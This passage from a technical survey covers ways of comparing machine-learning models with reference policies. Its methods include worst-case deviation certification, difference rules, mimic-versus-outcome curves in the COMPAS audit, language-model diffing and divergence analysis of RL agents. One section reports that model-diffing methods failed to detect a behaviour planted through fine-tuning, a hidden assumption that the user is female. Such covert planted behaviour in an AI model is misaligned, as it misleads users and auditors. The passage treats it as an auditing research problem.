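$D$ measures the deviation between the two scores, and $\mathcal{C}$ is the *certification set*, which is meant to contain every input the model might conceivably receive. It includes improbable inputs, such as a patient with a body temperature of 27°C, and may include people unlike those in the training data. How often an input occurs makes no difference. Wei and colleagues chose this approach because harmful outputs often come from situations that nobody anticipated.

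For a small table of features, $\mathcal{C}$ can be the whole input space. Otherwise, the analyst can start from recorded cases and let every feature vary within a radius $r$ of each one. A radius of 0 gives only the recorded cases, while 0.5 lets each numerical feature move by up to half a standard deviation. Categorical features such as occupation stay fixed until the radius reaches 1, when they can change to any other value.

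Checking every input one at a time is impossible when features vary continuously, so the calculation depends on the structure of the two models.

Suppose the model and the reference policy are both decision trees. Each leaf of a tree covers a box of inputs, such as everyone with an income below $30,000, and gives them all the same score. The method finds every pair of leaves, one from each tree, that overlap somewhere in $\mathcal{C}$, and compares their scores. In the invented example below, the reference tree uses only debt payments as a share of income, and the model uses only income. The cells show the deviation in the probability of approval.

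| | Income below $30,000 (model: 0.3) | Income of $30,000 or more (model: 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Debt payments above 52% of income (reference: 0.2) | 0.1 | **0.7** |
| Debt payments of 52% or less (reference: 0.8) | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Four comparisons cover every possible applicant. They give the exact maximum, 0.7, and show that it occurs among people with higher incomes and heavy debts. Comparing two trees with 50 leaves each takes at most 2,500 comparisons.

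**An additive model and a tree.** An additive model converts the sum of its curves into a score:

$$f(x)=g^{-1}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{d}f_j(x_j)\right)$$

Here $f_j$ is the curve for feature $j$, and $g^{-1}$ is an increasing function, for example one that turns log-odds into a probability. The reference score is constant within one leaf of the reference tree, so the largest deviation occurs where the model's total is highest or lowest. Because the curves are separate, the method can find each curve's highest and lowest points independently, then add up the highs and add up the lows. With 20 features of ten values each, it checks 200 values instead of $10^{20}$ combinations. This works only if the features can vary independently within the set. The method repeats the calculation for every leaf and keeps the largest result.

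A random forest averages the scores of many trees. Each input falls into one leaf of every tree, and the number of possible leaf combinations soon becomes too large to list. The method builds combinations one tree at a time. For each remaining tree, it assumes the most extreme leaf compatible with the choices so far, even if those leaves could not all occur together. This gives an upper bound on the deviation. Any complete combination gives a lower bound on the maximum, because it describes a real region of inputs. If the upper bound for a partial combination is below the largest deviation already found, the search can abandon that combination. Stopping the search early, as Wei and colleagues did after two hours, still gives a valid range for the true maximum.

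**A black box.** If an analyst can only submit inputs and observe outputs, the model might behave well at every input she tries and wildly at one in between. Any guarantee then requires an assumption about how quickly the deviation can change from one input to the next. Under such an assumption, the gap between the largest deviation found after $q$ queries and the true maximum is at most on the order of

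$$\left(\frac{\ln q}{q}\right)^{1/(v+2)}$$

The number $v$ is larger when many different inputs come close to the maximum, which makes the maximum itself harder to locate. If $v$ is 8, halving this bound takes roughly a thousand times as many queries. Wei and colleagues show that the bound improves when both models divide into a few regions where their scores change smoothly. It does not improve if only the reference is transparent, as is usually the case when comparing a neural network with a guideline, because the black box can still be just as irregular.

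A surrogate might seem to offer a way round this. If $\hat f$ is the surrogate and $D$ behaves like an ordinary distance, then

$$\max_{x\in\mathcal{C}} D(f,f_0)\le \max_{x\in\mathcal{C}} D(f,\hat f)+\max_{x\in\mathcal{C}} D(\hat f,f_0)$$

The last term is easy to calculate when the surrogate and the reference are both trees. But the middle term requires a limit on the surrogate's error at every input, which high average fidelity does not provide. In 2022, Wei and colleagues knew of no explanation method that provided such a limit.

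### Income and mortgage cases

Wei and colleagues first looked for large deviations in the Adult Income dataset, a standard set of records for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They assessed an additive model against a reference decision tree with eight leaves. The tree gave a 99.6% probability of high income to one group, married and well-educated people with high capital gains. The researchers searched this group for the people to whom the additive model gave the lowest probability.

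Among the recorded test cases, the lowest was a 29-year-old with no capital losses. When the radius reached 0.8, the search returned people who had reported capital losses of between $1,598 and $1,759. The additive model's curve for capital losses drops sharply in that range, which is odd because people who report such losses to reduce their tax usually have high incomes. Wei and colleagues suggest that the drop may be an artefact of the training data or the fitting process. A person could have found it by inspecting the curve, but the search showed where to look, which a test on recorded cases alone would not have done.

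The other cases come from American mortgage applications made in 2018. Wei and colleagues imagined that experts had approved an eight-leaf tree and now wanted to replace it with a more accurate additive model. They searched for applicants for whom the new model's prediction was much more or much less favourable than the tree's.

The applicants whom the new model rated far more favourably than the tree did all had debt payments above 52% of income and had all requested preapproval, a lender's early indication that it will probably grant a loan. The tree gave them a low probability of approval because of their debts, while the new model gave great weight to the preapproval request. An expert might well decide that the tree's rule is sound and that a preapproval request should not outweigh such heavy debts.

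The new model was far less favourable than the tree only for applicants in one leaf, a mixed group to whom the tree gave a 65.2% probability of approval. The largest deviations were for people with incomes of at most $28,500 who wanted to borrow slightly more than the property was worth. Once the radius reached 0.4, their debt payments also stood at 52% of income. It makes sense for a model to rate these applicants below the rest of the group, so the expert might conclude that the tree is too coarse and needs another split.

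The search found a large deviation in both mortgage cases, but the new model was probably at fault in one and the reference in the other. Telling which is at fault requires expert knowledge of lending. Wei and colleagues therefore treat a large deviation as a reason to investigate and advise against choosing models simply to minimize it. A small maximum deviation does not prove that a model is safe, because both models may make the same mistake. Wei and colleagues add that a dishonest developer could pick a reference that hides a model's faults.

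The maximum can also be too pessimistic, because the search can combine features in ways that may never occur. In the income data, some of the extreme inputs described a female husband, which Wei and colleagues consider impossible because they assume a husband is male. On another set of loans, the search reached applicants with an annual income of $100. A maximum also gives the same weight to a deviation that affects one person in a million as to one that affects thousands. Reporting the maximum together with an average can show both how large the difference gets and how common it is.

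### Extensions since 2022

Later researchers have tried to bring similar guarantees to neural networks. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) proves that deciding whether two networks of a common type always choose the same class is coNP-complete. It is quick to check whether the networks differ on a given input, but no known method can efficiently prove in every case that they never differ.

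Exact checks are possible in smaller settings. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) compares small circuits inside transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with short readable programs. A solver searches a defined set of inputs and either finds one on which the circuit and the program differ or proves that there is none. The proof covers an exact mathematical version of the circuit, which can differ slightly from the rounded arithmetic that a computer performs. For tree ensembles, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes an algorithm that finds the smallest single tree that reproduces the ensemble's output on every possible input, though that tree may still be too large to read.

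Li, Song and Li (2026) relax the worst-case requirement in *SimCert*, which compares neural networks with compressed copies that run on cheaper hardware. They point out that two copies may both fail a worst-case test even though one deviates too far on 0.5% of inputs and the other on 10%. Their test requires the scores to stay within a tolerance $\epsilon$ on at least a share $\gamma$ of the inputs. In the basic definition, this share is measured by volume of the input space, so a region with no real cases counts as much as an equally large region with many. The method also relies on the two networks having nearly the same internal weights, which a network and a clinical guideline do not have.

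*Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration* (2024) avoids that requirement. It calculates the probability that a neural network and a random forest disagree near a given input, under a stated distribution of inputs. The calculation was demanding even with a forest of eight trees.

*Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to search for the largest box around an input in which an explanation remains faithful to the model, using only queries to the model. The simplest version tests $Q$ random points in a box and accepts the box if the explanation is faithful enough at all of them. If the explanation fails on a share $p$ of the box, the chance of missing every failure is at most $e^{-Qp}$. With 1,000 points, this bound is about 1 in 22,000 when failures fill 1% of the box, but 90% when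 they fill 0.01%. More elaborate versions concentrate their queries around the points where fidelity is lowest.

Such searches become much harder as the number of features grows. *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations* (2024) proves that even approximating the largest faithful box can require on the order of $\binom{D}{\lfloor D/2\rfloor}$ model evaluations, where $D$ is the number of features. This is 252 for 10 features and about 155 million for 30.

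*Differences That Matter* (2025) gives up guarantees to search over images and text. It uses an auditing model to produce questions and images on which a target model and a reference model give different answers. To find the target's weaknesses, it uses a group of other models as the reference and treats their consensus as a strong sign of the correct answer. If the target is right and the others share a mistake, the audit will record the target's correct answer as a failure.

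## Describing the differences in rules and curves

The agreement rate measures how often a model and a reference policy agree, and the largest deviation shows one place where they differ. A loan officer who works with the model also needs to know which kinds of cases they differ on, such as "it departs from our credit policy mainly for self-employed people with low incomes". Analysts can describe these differences with rules, curves or ordinary prose.

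### Precision and recall of a difference rule

A *difference rule* is a readable condition meant to pick out the cases that two policies decide differently. Suppose a model and a credit policy disagree on 100 of 1,000 loan applications. An analyst proposes the rule "self-employed and earning less than $40,000", with these invented results:

| | The policies disagree | The policies agree |
|---|---|---|
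| The rule applies | 60 | 20 |
| The rule does not apply | 40 | 880 |

*Precision* is the share of cases picked out by the rule that are real disagreements, here 60 of 80, or 75%. *Recall* is the share of real disagreements that the rule picks out, here 60 of 100, or 60%. Tightening a rule usually raises precision and lowers recall. If the analyst adds "and asking for more than $20,000", the rule might pick out only 30 cases, 27 of them real disagreements, which would raise precision to 90% and lower recall to 27%.

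The officer can work out which policy approves the loan, although the rule does not specify it. She applies the credit policy by hand and reverses its answer whenever the difference rule applies. This gives her a prediction for each of the model's decisions, so the credit policy and the difference rule together form a surrogate.

When only two decisions are possible, her prediction is correct exactly when the difference rule is correct. She correctly predicts the model's decision on 940 applications, compared with 900 if she ignores the rule and assumes that the model follows the credit policy. The rule corrects 60 predictions and makes 20 others wrong. If its precision were below 50%, it would introduce more errors than it corrected, and she would predict the model better without it.

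### Learning rules from the disagreements

DeltaXplainer is a method for finding difference rules automatically, which Rida, Lesot and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules*. It has four steps:

1. Pool the data on which the two models were trained.
2. Run both models on every input and label the input "same" or "different".
3. Fit a decision tree to these labels.
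4. Keep the branches that end in "different" and rewrite each as a rule, merging repeated tests. "Income above $20,000, above $30,000 and at most $50,000" becomes "income between $30,000 and $50,000".

The second step needs only the models' decisions, so one of the models could be a clinical guideline or a credit policy. Rida and colleagues tested the method only on pairs of random forests in which the second was a retrained version of the first.

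They chose a single tree because its branches never overlap, so at most one rule applies to any case. Methods that add up many rules can be confusing to read. *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (2026) gives an example from RuleFit, one such method, applied to measurements of crabs. Two of its rules each covered 38 crabs in the training data and shared 36 of them, yet one lowered the model's score by 1.23 and the other raised it by 0.17.

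In each experiment, Rida and colleagues took 10,000 records in sequence and trained a forest on the first part. They then altered the later records to imitate a change in the world and trained a second forest on all the records. For a dataset of synthetic loan applications, they added a large fixed amount to the later applicants' ages, salaries and education levels. DeltaXplainer described the difference between the resulting forests in four rules, one of which covered applicants with a salary above 170,824.88, an education level above 9.17 and an age of at most 129.62. The impossible ages come from the artificial shift and correctly indicate that it caused the forests to disagree.

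The results depended heavily on the kind of change. These are averages for a dataset of electricity prices, when each branch of the tree had to contain at least 1% of the records:

| Change to the later records | Precision | Recall | Number of rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount added | 0.86 | 0.82 | 7.5 |
| Values shuffled between records | 0.57 | 0.51 | 30.3 |
| Random noise added | 0.52 | 0.25 | 2.0 |

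A fixed shift concentrates the disagreements in one part of the input space, where a few rules can enclose them. In one version of the loan data, a single rule with two conditions found every disagreement with no false alarms. Shuffling scatters the disagreements. The published scores imply that the shuffled forests differed on roughly 45% of the electricity records, so predicting a disagreement on every record would have had a precision of about 0.45, not far below the 0.57 achieved with 30 rules.

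With noise, the forests disagreed only on small groups of records, about 5% of the total by the same calculation. A branch ends in "different" only if the forests disagree on most of its records. When every branch had to hold at least 10% of the records, no branch could contain a majority of disagreements, so the method returned no rules. A user might take the empty list to mean that the forests were the same.

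Removing the minimum size does not solve the problem. On the noisy electricity data, the unrestricted tree produced about 62 rules, with precision and recall both at 0.39. At that precision, using the rules to predict the second forest would be less accurate than assuming it had not changed.

### One tree for both policies

DeltaXplainer's rules show where two models disagree but not how each one reaches its decision. *Interpretable Differencing of Machine Learning Models* (Haldar, Saha and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with a joint surrogate tree, which imitates both models at once. The two models share the splits at the top of the tree and have separate branches lower down.

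At each point in the shared part, the algorithm looks for the feature $j$ and threshold $t$ that best sort both models' decisions:

$$\min_{j,t}\left[H(j,t,y_1)+H(j,t,y_2)\right]$$

Here $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two models' decisions on the cases that reach that point, and $H$ measures how mixed the decisions would remain after the split. The shared part ends once at most one more split would sort at least one model's decisions perfectly, and each model then gets its own branches. Any two overlapping leaves, one from each model, that give different decisions produce a difference rule.

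For instance, a shared question might separate applicants by whether they earn at least $30,000. Among those who do, the credit policy might refuse anyone whose debt payments exceed 52% of income, while the model refuses only above 60%. The tree then shows that both use debt to decide, but that only the model approves higher earners with debt payments between 52% and 60%.

Haldar and colleagues compared joint trees with separate trees fitted to each model. On 13 datasets, with trees at most six questions deep, separate trees produced an average of 337 difference rules and joint trees produced 21, few enough for a person to read. Precision was about the same, but the joint trees' recall was 23% lower on average, meaning they missed more disagreements.

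The evaluation also included a direct tree, which learns "same" or "different" as DeltaXplainer does. The measure was F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$. The joint tree's F1 was 90% higher on average, but much of that gain came from cases where both scores were tiny, such as 0.10 against 0.02. The joint tree scored higher in 11 of 18 comparisons and lower in six, and the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The direct tree also needed fewer rules, about 11 compared with 16. The main advantage of a joint tree is therefore the context it gives.

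One case study shows why context can be useful. A company had adjusted an advertising model because it predicted too many sales to people who did not own their homes. The joint tree showed that the adjustment had made the problem worse for non-homeowners outside the ages of 25 to 34, for whom the adjusted model predicted sales where the original had not.

Two of the comparisons pair a neural network with a decision tree, which is close to comparing a learned model with a transparent policy. The networks and trees disagreed on 8% of people in the Adult Income data and 11% of cases in a set of telescope readings. The joint trees found only about a sixth of these disagreements, with precision of 46% and 42%. Precision was below 50% in five of the ten comparisons that Haldar and colleagues report in detail for tasks with two possible answers.

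An extra round of splitting inside the predicted regions of disagreement raised precision by 11% on average and lowered recall by 15%. Haldar and colleagues treat both models as black boxes, so their tree can misstate a policy even when its rules are readable. An analyst who starts from a readable guideline might avoid this by keeping the guideline's branches at the top of the tree and fitting only the learned model's decisions beneath them.

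### Comparing curves

Rules suit decisions that change at a threshold. For risk scores, an auditor may want to know how much each feature raises or lowers the score. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018) presents a method for auditors who have records with a black box's scores and the real outcomes, but cannot run it themselves.

The method fits two additive models to the same records. The *mimic model* learns to predict the black box's scores, and the *outcome model* learns to predict what happened. The outcome model serves as the reference policy. Since each model is a sum of curves, the auditor can subtract one from the other, feature by feature:

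$$s_j(x_j)-o_j(x_j)$$

Here $s_j$ is the mimic model's curve for feature $j$ and $o_j$ is the outcome model's. A positive difference at age 30 means the black box appears to assign 30-year-olds a higher risk than the outcomes support. To separate real differences from noise, Tan and colleagues retrained both models on many subsets of the records and calculated a 95% confidence interval at each point on the curve.

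Both models must have the same form. Otherwise, an auditor comparing their curves could mistake the effects of their different forms for a fault in the black box. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports that, across 24 datasets, feature importances had an average correlation of 0.68 between two tree-based models, but only 0.42 between a tree-based model and a linear one.

The scores must also be on the same scale as the outcomes. A Chicago Police score for the risk of involvement in a shooting was barely related to the real risk below 350 points, but above that the two rose sharply together. Tan and colleagues first rescaled such scores to rise linearly with the log-odds of the outcome.

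They checked the method on scores whose workings were at least partly known. One was a simple rule for estimating whether someone stopped by New York police had a weapon. It gave three points for a suspicious object, one for the sight or sound of criminal activity, and one for a bulge in clothing. From 126,457 records with 40 features, the mimic model recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1, and gave the other features zero weight. In the Chicago data, the mimic model's curves were flat for the eight features that the police said they did not use, including race and sex.

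The best-known audit concerned COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had obtained the data from Broward County through a public records request. For the number of previous offences, the mimic and outcome curves largely matched. They also matched for ages between 20 and 70. Elsewhere they differed:

- COMPAS appeared to treat 18- and 19-year-olds as low risk, although the outcome model put the youngest defendants at the highest risk.
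- It appeared to give Black defendants more risk, and white defendants less, than the recorded outcomes supported.
- It appeared to overstate the risk for women and understate it for men.

Some of these differences are based on little data. Only 3% of the defendants were aged 18 to 20, and 19% were women. Tan and colleagues also warn that the outcomes may themselves reflect discrimination against Black people, in which case a score that matched them perfectly could still be unfair.

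More seriously, the mimic model did not imitate COMPAS well. Its typical error was about 2 points on a scale of 1 to 10, and a random forest did no better. Tan and colleagues suspected that COMPAS used information missing from ProPublica's data and devised a test for this. If a missing feature affects both the score and the outcome, the mimic model and the outcome model should tend to make large errors on the same people. For COMPAS, the correlation between the two sets of errors was between 0.10 and 0.13, at 95% confidence. For the other three scores, it was close to zero.

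A shortage of records was a less likely cause, because adding 3,000 people to the mimic model's training data reduced its error only from 2.0 to 1.98. However, the test would miss a feature that COMPAS used but that had no bearing on reoffending, because such a feature would not make the errors coincide.

Missing features also complicate the result on race. If COMPAS used a feature that is absent from the data and differs between Black and white defendants, the mimic model may attribute that feature's effect to race. The curve would then correctly show that COMPAS gave the groups different scores, but it would not show that COMPAS used race as an input. Tan and colleagues include race in the mimic model because leaving it out would spread any bias across other features and make it harder to see.

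The fourth audit used loans made between 2007 and 2011 by Lending Club, an online lender. According to the outcome model, having a mortgage raised the risk of default more in 2007 and 2008, around the subprime housing crisis, than in later years. The mimic model showed a much weaker effect. Lending Club may have been slow to update its score as conditions changed, though the curves alone cannot confirm this.

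### Errors in the description

A joint tree or a pair of curves is a surrogate, like a tree extracted from a single model, so an apparent difference between the models may come from the fitting. Comparing two fitted trees leaf by leaf shows exactly how the trees differ, but either tree may misrepresent its model.

In an earlier paper, *What Changed?*, Nair, Mattetti and colleagues (2021) fitted a set of rules to each of two models and matched the most similar rules. On the Adult Income data, they compared a random forest with a set of boosted trees, another method that combines many trees. Two rules matched, and four described high earners whom only the boosted trees seemed to identify. But the forest might have identified some of them too, because the rules reproduced only 81% of its decisions, compared with 94% of the boosted trees' decisions.

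Fitting can also hide a real change. Two rule sets may look different only because they use different but closely related features, so Nair and colleagues added a penalty for dropping a rule that described the first model. This made the rule sets easier to compare. To test this method, they changed the training labels of cases covered by one rule and checked whether the comparison revealed the change. It almost always did when the penalty was small and the change was large. With a large penalty, the old rule often stayed in the rule set even though the data no longer supported it.

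*Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues, 2023) checks for the kind of instability that Bastani and colleagues found in extracted trees. It refits a tree to slightly different data and measures how often pairs of cases stay together or apart. An analyst could do the same with difference rules before showing them to a user.

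Adding rules to describe the errors in the difference rules doesn't solve the problem, because the new rules will have errors too. Precision and recall on fresh cases at least show how large those errors are. The loan officer can check a single decision without difference rules by applying the credit policy and comparing the result with the model's answer. She needs the rules to know in advance which kinds of applicant to watch.

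### Descriptions written by language models

More recent methods use a language model to write the description. In *VERBA*, Doda, Javaji and Zhu (2025) gave a language model a table of cases with the decisions of two classifiers and asked it to explain how the classifiers differed. A second language model then received the explanation, new cases and one classifier's decisions, and tried to predict the other classifier's decisions. This tests whether a description is informative without anyone having to judge how convincing it sounds.

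For pairs of decision trees that disagreed on 20% to 25% of cases, Doda and colleagues report overall accuracy of up to 80%, or 90% when the first language model also saw the structure of the trees. The 80% is little better than the accuracy from copying the known classifier's decision, which would be right whenever the two agreed, or 75% to 80% of the time.

Accuracy on the disagreements alone is more informative, because copying the other classifier's decisions would score zero there. For pairs of logistic regression models on a blood-donation dataset, the second language model used the best description to correctly predict 64% of the decisions on which the classifiers differed. It also got 17% of the shared decisions wrong, so the description led it to predict some differences that did not exist.

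Predicting a disagreement is easier than describing it. *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* (2026) reports that one model's internal representation of an input can be used to predict how far other models' representations of it will differ. Such a prediction could warn a user about an unusual case, but it does not provide a readable rule that describes the difference.

Language models are harder to compare because their outputs are free text. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of language models 1,000 prompts from real users. Another language model listed the differences between each pair of answers, and the method grouped similar differences and summarised each group as a hypothesis, such as "model A uses more tables". The paper compared this method with one based on a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks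 another model's internal activity into features that people can often label.

Each hypothesis was tested on 500 new prompts. Its *frequency* is the share of prompts on which the behaviour appears, and its *accuracy* is the share of those on which the hypothesis names the right model. The hypothesis that a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice gave harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of 3.4%, or about 17 prompts. A single score combining the two measures could have made this rare but reliable difference look like a common but doubtful one.

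The two methods performed about equally well but produced different kinds of descriptions. For two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the first method reported that the newer version used tables to organise information, while the autoencoder method reported more pipe and hyphen characters, the symbols that form those tables. A direct count confirmed that the share of answers containing tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

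Accuracy resembles precision, but frequency does not measure recall, because nobody has a complete list of the ways two language models differ. Kempf and colleagues could check for a missed difference only where they knew one had been planted. They used a model fine-tuned to assume that its user was female, and neither method detected the assumption. Both methods did detect real side effects of the fine-tuning, such as shorter and less detailed answers. The assumption never appeared in the wording of the model's answers to the prompts used, so no comparison of the answers could have found it.

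## Comparing agents that act over many steps

A lender's decision about one applicant does not affect who applies next, so an analyst can compare two credit policies one application at a time. In intensive care, however, one decision can affect the patient's condition at the next. If a learned model starts vasopressin when the guideline would have delayed it, the patient's blood pressure and norepinephrine dose change. When the next decision is made an hour later, the patient may be in a condition that following the guideline might never have produced.

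### Disagreement over a whole run

A *run* is one complete sequence of states and actions, such as a patient's stay in intensive care. If two policies agree on 95% of steps and their disagreements are independent, the chance that they agree on every step of a 20-step run is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. A guideline that matches a model on 95% of decisions may therefore match the whole course of treatment for only about one patient in three.

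Disagreements often come in clusters, however. A patient whose norepinephrine dose stays between 0.20 and 0.25 µg/kg/min all day falls in the disagreement region every hour. The same 5% of steps could make up every step of 5% of the runs, or could be spread across all runs, with one disagreement in each. The analyst should therefore count the runs that contain a disagreement as well as the steps.

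The agreement rate also depends on which policy is in control. In the simplified example, the model starts vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.20 and the guideline starts it above 0.25. Suppose that starting is a single decision that nobody reverses, and that the dose rises each hour through 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.22 and 0.28. A doctor who follows the guideline starts vasopressin in the fifth hour. The model would have started it in the third and fourth hours, so the policies agree on three of five decisions, or 60%. If the doctor follows the model instead, she starts in the third hour and has no more decisions to make, so the policies agree on two of three, or 67%.

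A program that learns by imitating an expert can make many more mistakes when it acts on its own than its error rate on the expert's states would suggest. According to *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010), a program that errs on a share $\epsilon$ of the states the expert visits can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps under its own control. One mistake may take it to states that the expert never visited, where its training is of little use. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) calls this change of states covariate shift.

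With 20 steps and an error rate of 5%, $T^2\epsilon$ is 20, which would mean a mistake at every step. Ross and colleagues also cite a less extreme example, in which a program predicts a sequence and uses each output as its next input. The expected number of mistakes is

$$\frac{T}{2}-\frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{T+1}}{4\epsilon}+\frac{1}{2}$$

This comes to about 6 mistakes in 20 steps, compared with 1 when the program always receives the correct previous output. Continuous actions, such as drug doses, can make this worse. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) argues that the loss from an imitator's errors can then grow exponentially with the number of steps, relative to its error on the expert's states, even when the imitator and expert both follow simple policies.

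These results matter for surrogates because surrogates also imitate. A tree that matches an agent on 95% of the states the agent visits may soon diverge from the agent's path if the tree chooses the actions. If the tree only has to explain the agent, its fidelity should be measured on the states the agent visits. Similarly, a doctor who plans to follow the model needs to know how often the guideline agrees with it on the states that the model's decisions lead to. If she plans to follow the guideline and consult the model as a second opinion, agreement on the states that the guideline leads to matters more. Hospital records provide neither set of states, because they contain the states that followed from clinicians' decisions.

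In a simulator, an analyst can measure agreement on the model's states by letting the model act and applying the reference policy at each step. Ross and colleagues collect training data similarly, letting the learner act and recording what the expert would do in each state it reaches. They prove that an error rate $\epsilon$ measured on the learner's own states gives a better guarantee. If a single mistake adds at most $u$ to the total loss when the expert takes over afterwards, the learner's extra loss over $T$ steps is at most $uT\epsilon$.

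### Following both policies after a split

Counting how often two agents disagree does not show what happens afterward. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2022) introduces a method called Disagreements, which makes short videos of two agents diverging. The method requires a simulator that can return to an earlier state.

The method runs one agent, the leader, and checks at every step what the other agent, the disagreer, would do. When their actions differ, the disagreer takes over for a fixed number of steps while the program records its path. The simulator then returns to the point of disagreement, and the leader continues until the next disagreement. After several runs, the agents swap roles, because the leader determines which states come up. If the leader always keeps to the right-hand lane, for example, the runs never show what either agent does in the left-hand lane.

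This process can produce far more disagreements than anyone could watch, so the method ranks them by how far apart the two paths end. It uses the agents' Q-values, which are their estimates of the total future reward from taking each action in a given state. After rescaling each agent's Q-values to run from 0 to 1, the method takes the highest one in a state as that agent's value for the state. It then adds the two agents' values together. If the paths end in states $s^L$ and $s^D$ for the leader and the disagreer, the importance of the disagreement is

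$$\left|V(s^L)-V(s^D)\right|,\qquad V(s)=V^L(s)+V^D(s)$$

Amitai and Amir measure the importance of a disagreement by comparing the states where the two agents' paths end, because even a strong initial disagreement may not change the outcome. Suppose the leader's path ends in a state that the agents value at 0.8 and 0.7, and the disagreer's path ends in one that they value at 0.3 and 0.2. The totals are 1.5 and 0.5, so the importance is the difference, 1.0. If one car overtakes on the left, the other overtakes on the right, and both end up in the same place, the importance is zero.

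The final summary contains five clips, each showing the moments before and after a split. To keep them varied, the method rejects a clip that starts or ends in the same state as another, or that shares more than a few states with it. It also rejects pairs of paths that have met again just before the end.

The score can miss an important kind of disagreement, in which the agents rank the outcomes in opposite order. Suppose each agent values the end of its own path at 0.9 and the end of the other's at 0.2. The two agents' values add up to 1.1 for each end, so the importance is zero. The method gives high scores to disagreements in which both agents value the same outcome more, which helps to identify the better agent but not to reveal a difference in goals.

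### Comparing outcomes and consequences

Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, look for differences in goals. They split runs in the same way and record the state that each agent reaches after $k$ steps, which they call the outcome. They then try to separate disagreements that arise because one agent is less capable from those that arise because the agents have different preferences. A disagreement counts as a matter of preference if it meets three conditions:

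- The agents are confident in their choices. The method converts each agent's Q-values into shares that add up to 1, and the average of the two agents' largest shares must exceed 0.8.
- The agents place a similar value on the state where they split, to within 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.
- Each agent places a similar value on its own outcome, again to within 0.1.

Gajcin and colleagues tested this on simulated cars that had to merge into a lane occupied by another vehicle. A cautious agent slowed down and merged behind it. The team trained other agents with an increasing reward for progress along the road, then compared each one with the cautious agent and with a twin trained for the same time on the same reward. Each comparison used 1,000 runs.

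| Reward weight on progress | Disagreements with the cautious agent | Of these, preference-based | Disagreements with the twin | Of these, preference-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,490 | 0 | 2,910 | 0 |
| 2 | 2,779 | 182 | 2,000 | 0 |
| 3 | 2,464 | 216 | 1,843 | 0 |
| 4 | 2,756 | 927 | 2,000 | 0 |

Twins with the same goal and amount of training still disagreed about twice per run. At a weight of 1, the agent disagreed more often with its twin than with the cautious agent. So a raw count of disagreements would have been a poor guide to which agents drove differently. The filtered counts fit the agents' behaviour better, because the agent with a weight of 1 merged behind the other vehicle, as the cautious agent did, and the rest merged in front.

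The filter also found no preference-based disagreements with agents that had trained for only a tenth as long. This result is hard to interpret because the filter rejects a disagreement that fails any one of the three conditions. For example, the filter would also find none between two agents that had opposite goals but little confidence in their choices. Gajcin and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand and name this as a limitation.

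For the disagreements that pass the filter, the method tests whether each feature of the outcomes differs significantly between the two agents. The result is a statement that one agent prefers, for example, states with a lower speed and a position less far along the road. A driver could understand a statement about these two features, but the full statement covers five, including heading and steering angle, and does not explain how they combine into a way of driving.

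van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, start from a user's question instead of a second agent. In their example, an agent crosses a grid that contains a forest, traps and a monster. A user might ask why it goes up and then right, instead of going right until it meets a wall and then up. The method turns the suggested route into an alternative policy by adding a bonus $Q_I$ to the agent's own Q-values $Q_t$:

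$$Q_f(s,a)=Q_t(s,a)+Q_I(s,a)$$

The bonus favours the actions the user suggested and fades with distance from the state in question. The alternative policy therefore follows the suggestion at first and gradually returns to the agent's usual behaviour. The method simulates both policies for several steps and translates the results into terms such as "in the forest" or "next to the monster". It then removes the consequences the two paths share.

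Suppose the agent's path goes through the forest and reaches the goal, while the user's path ends next to the monster. The simpler explanation lists only what is unique to the agent's path, here the forest and the goal. The user would not learn about the monster, the main drawback of the path she suggested. A fuller explanation also lists what is unique to her path.

### Using a guideline as the second policy

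Amitai and Amir compared two learned agents, as did Gajcin and colleagues. Van der Waa and colleagues used an alternative policy that comes partly from the user and partly from the agent. With some changes, all three methods could use a transparent reference policy in place of the second agent or the alternative policy.

Splitting a run works the same way, because it requires only that the reference policy give an action in every state. A coded guideline does this if it covers the states that the model leads to. For instance, a rule for when to start vasopressin may not cover a patient who has already been on the drug for six hours.

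Ranking the splits is harder because a guideline has no Q-values. If the analyst uses only the model's Q-values, the model's departures from the guideline will tend to look good, as they did for the lender that used its model's default probabilities. She could instead run the guideline many times from each end state and average the results, using a measure of success that does not come from the model. Without values for the guideline, she also cannot apply the filter of Gajcin and colleagues, but she can still compare outcomes directly, such as whether patients have higher blood pressure or need less norepinephrine six hours after a split.

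The length of the paths also affects the comparison. The Disagreements videos followed the agents for 5 steps in one game and 10 in another. Six hours is long enough to see how vasopressin affects blood pressure but not whether it affects survival, so a short comparison may favour whichever policy acts sooner.

When the reference is a guideline, the analyst can switch from the agent's policy to the guideline instead of constructing an alternative from the user's question. The method of van der Waa and colleagues estimates what would happen if the agent took a different route for a while and then resumed its own policy. A doctor considering whether to override one recommendation needs this estimate. A hospital considering whether to adopt the model needs to know what would happen if nobody used the model again, which the analyst can estimate by following the guideline to the end.

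### When the second path has to be simulated

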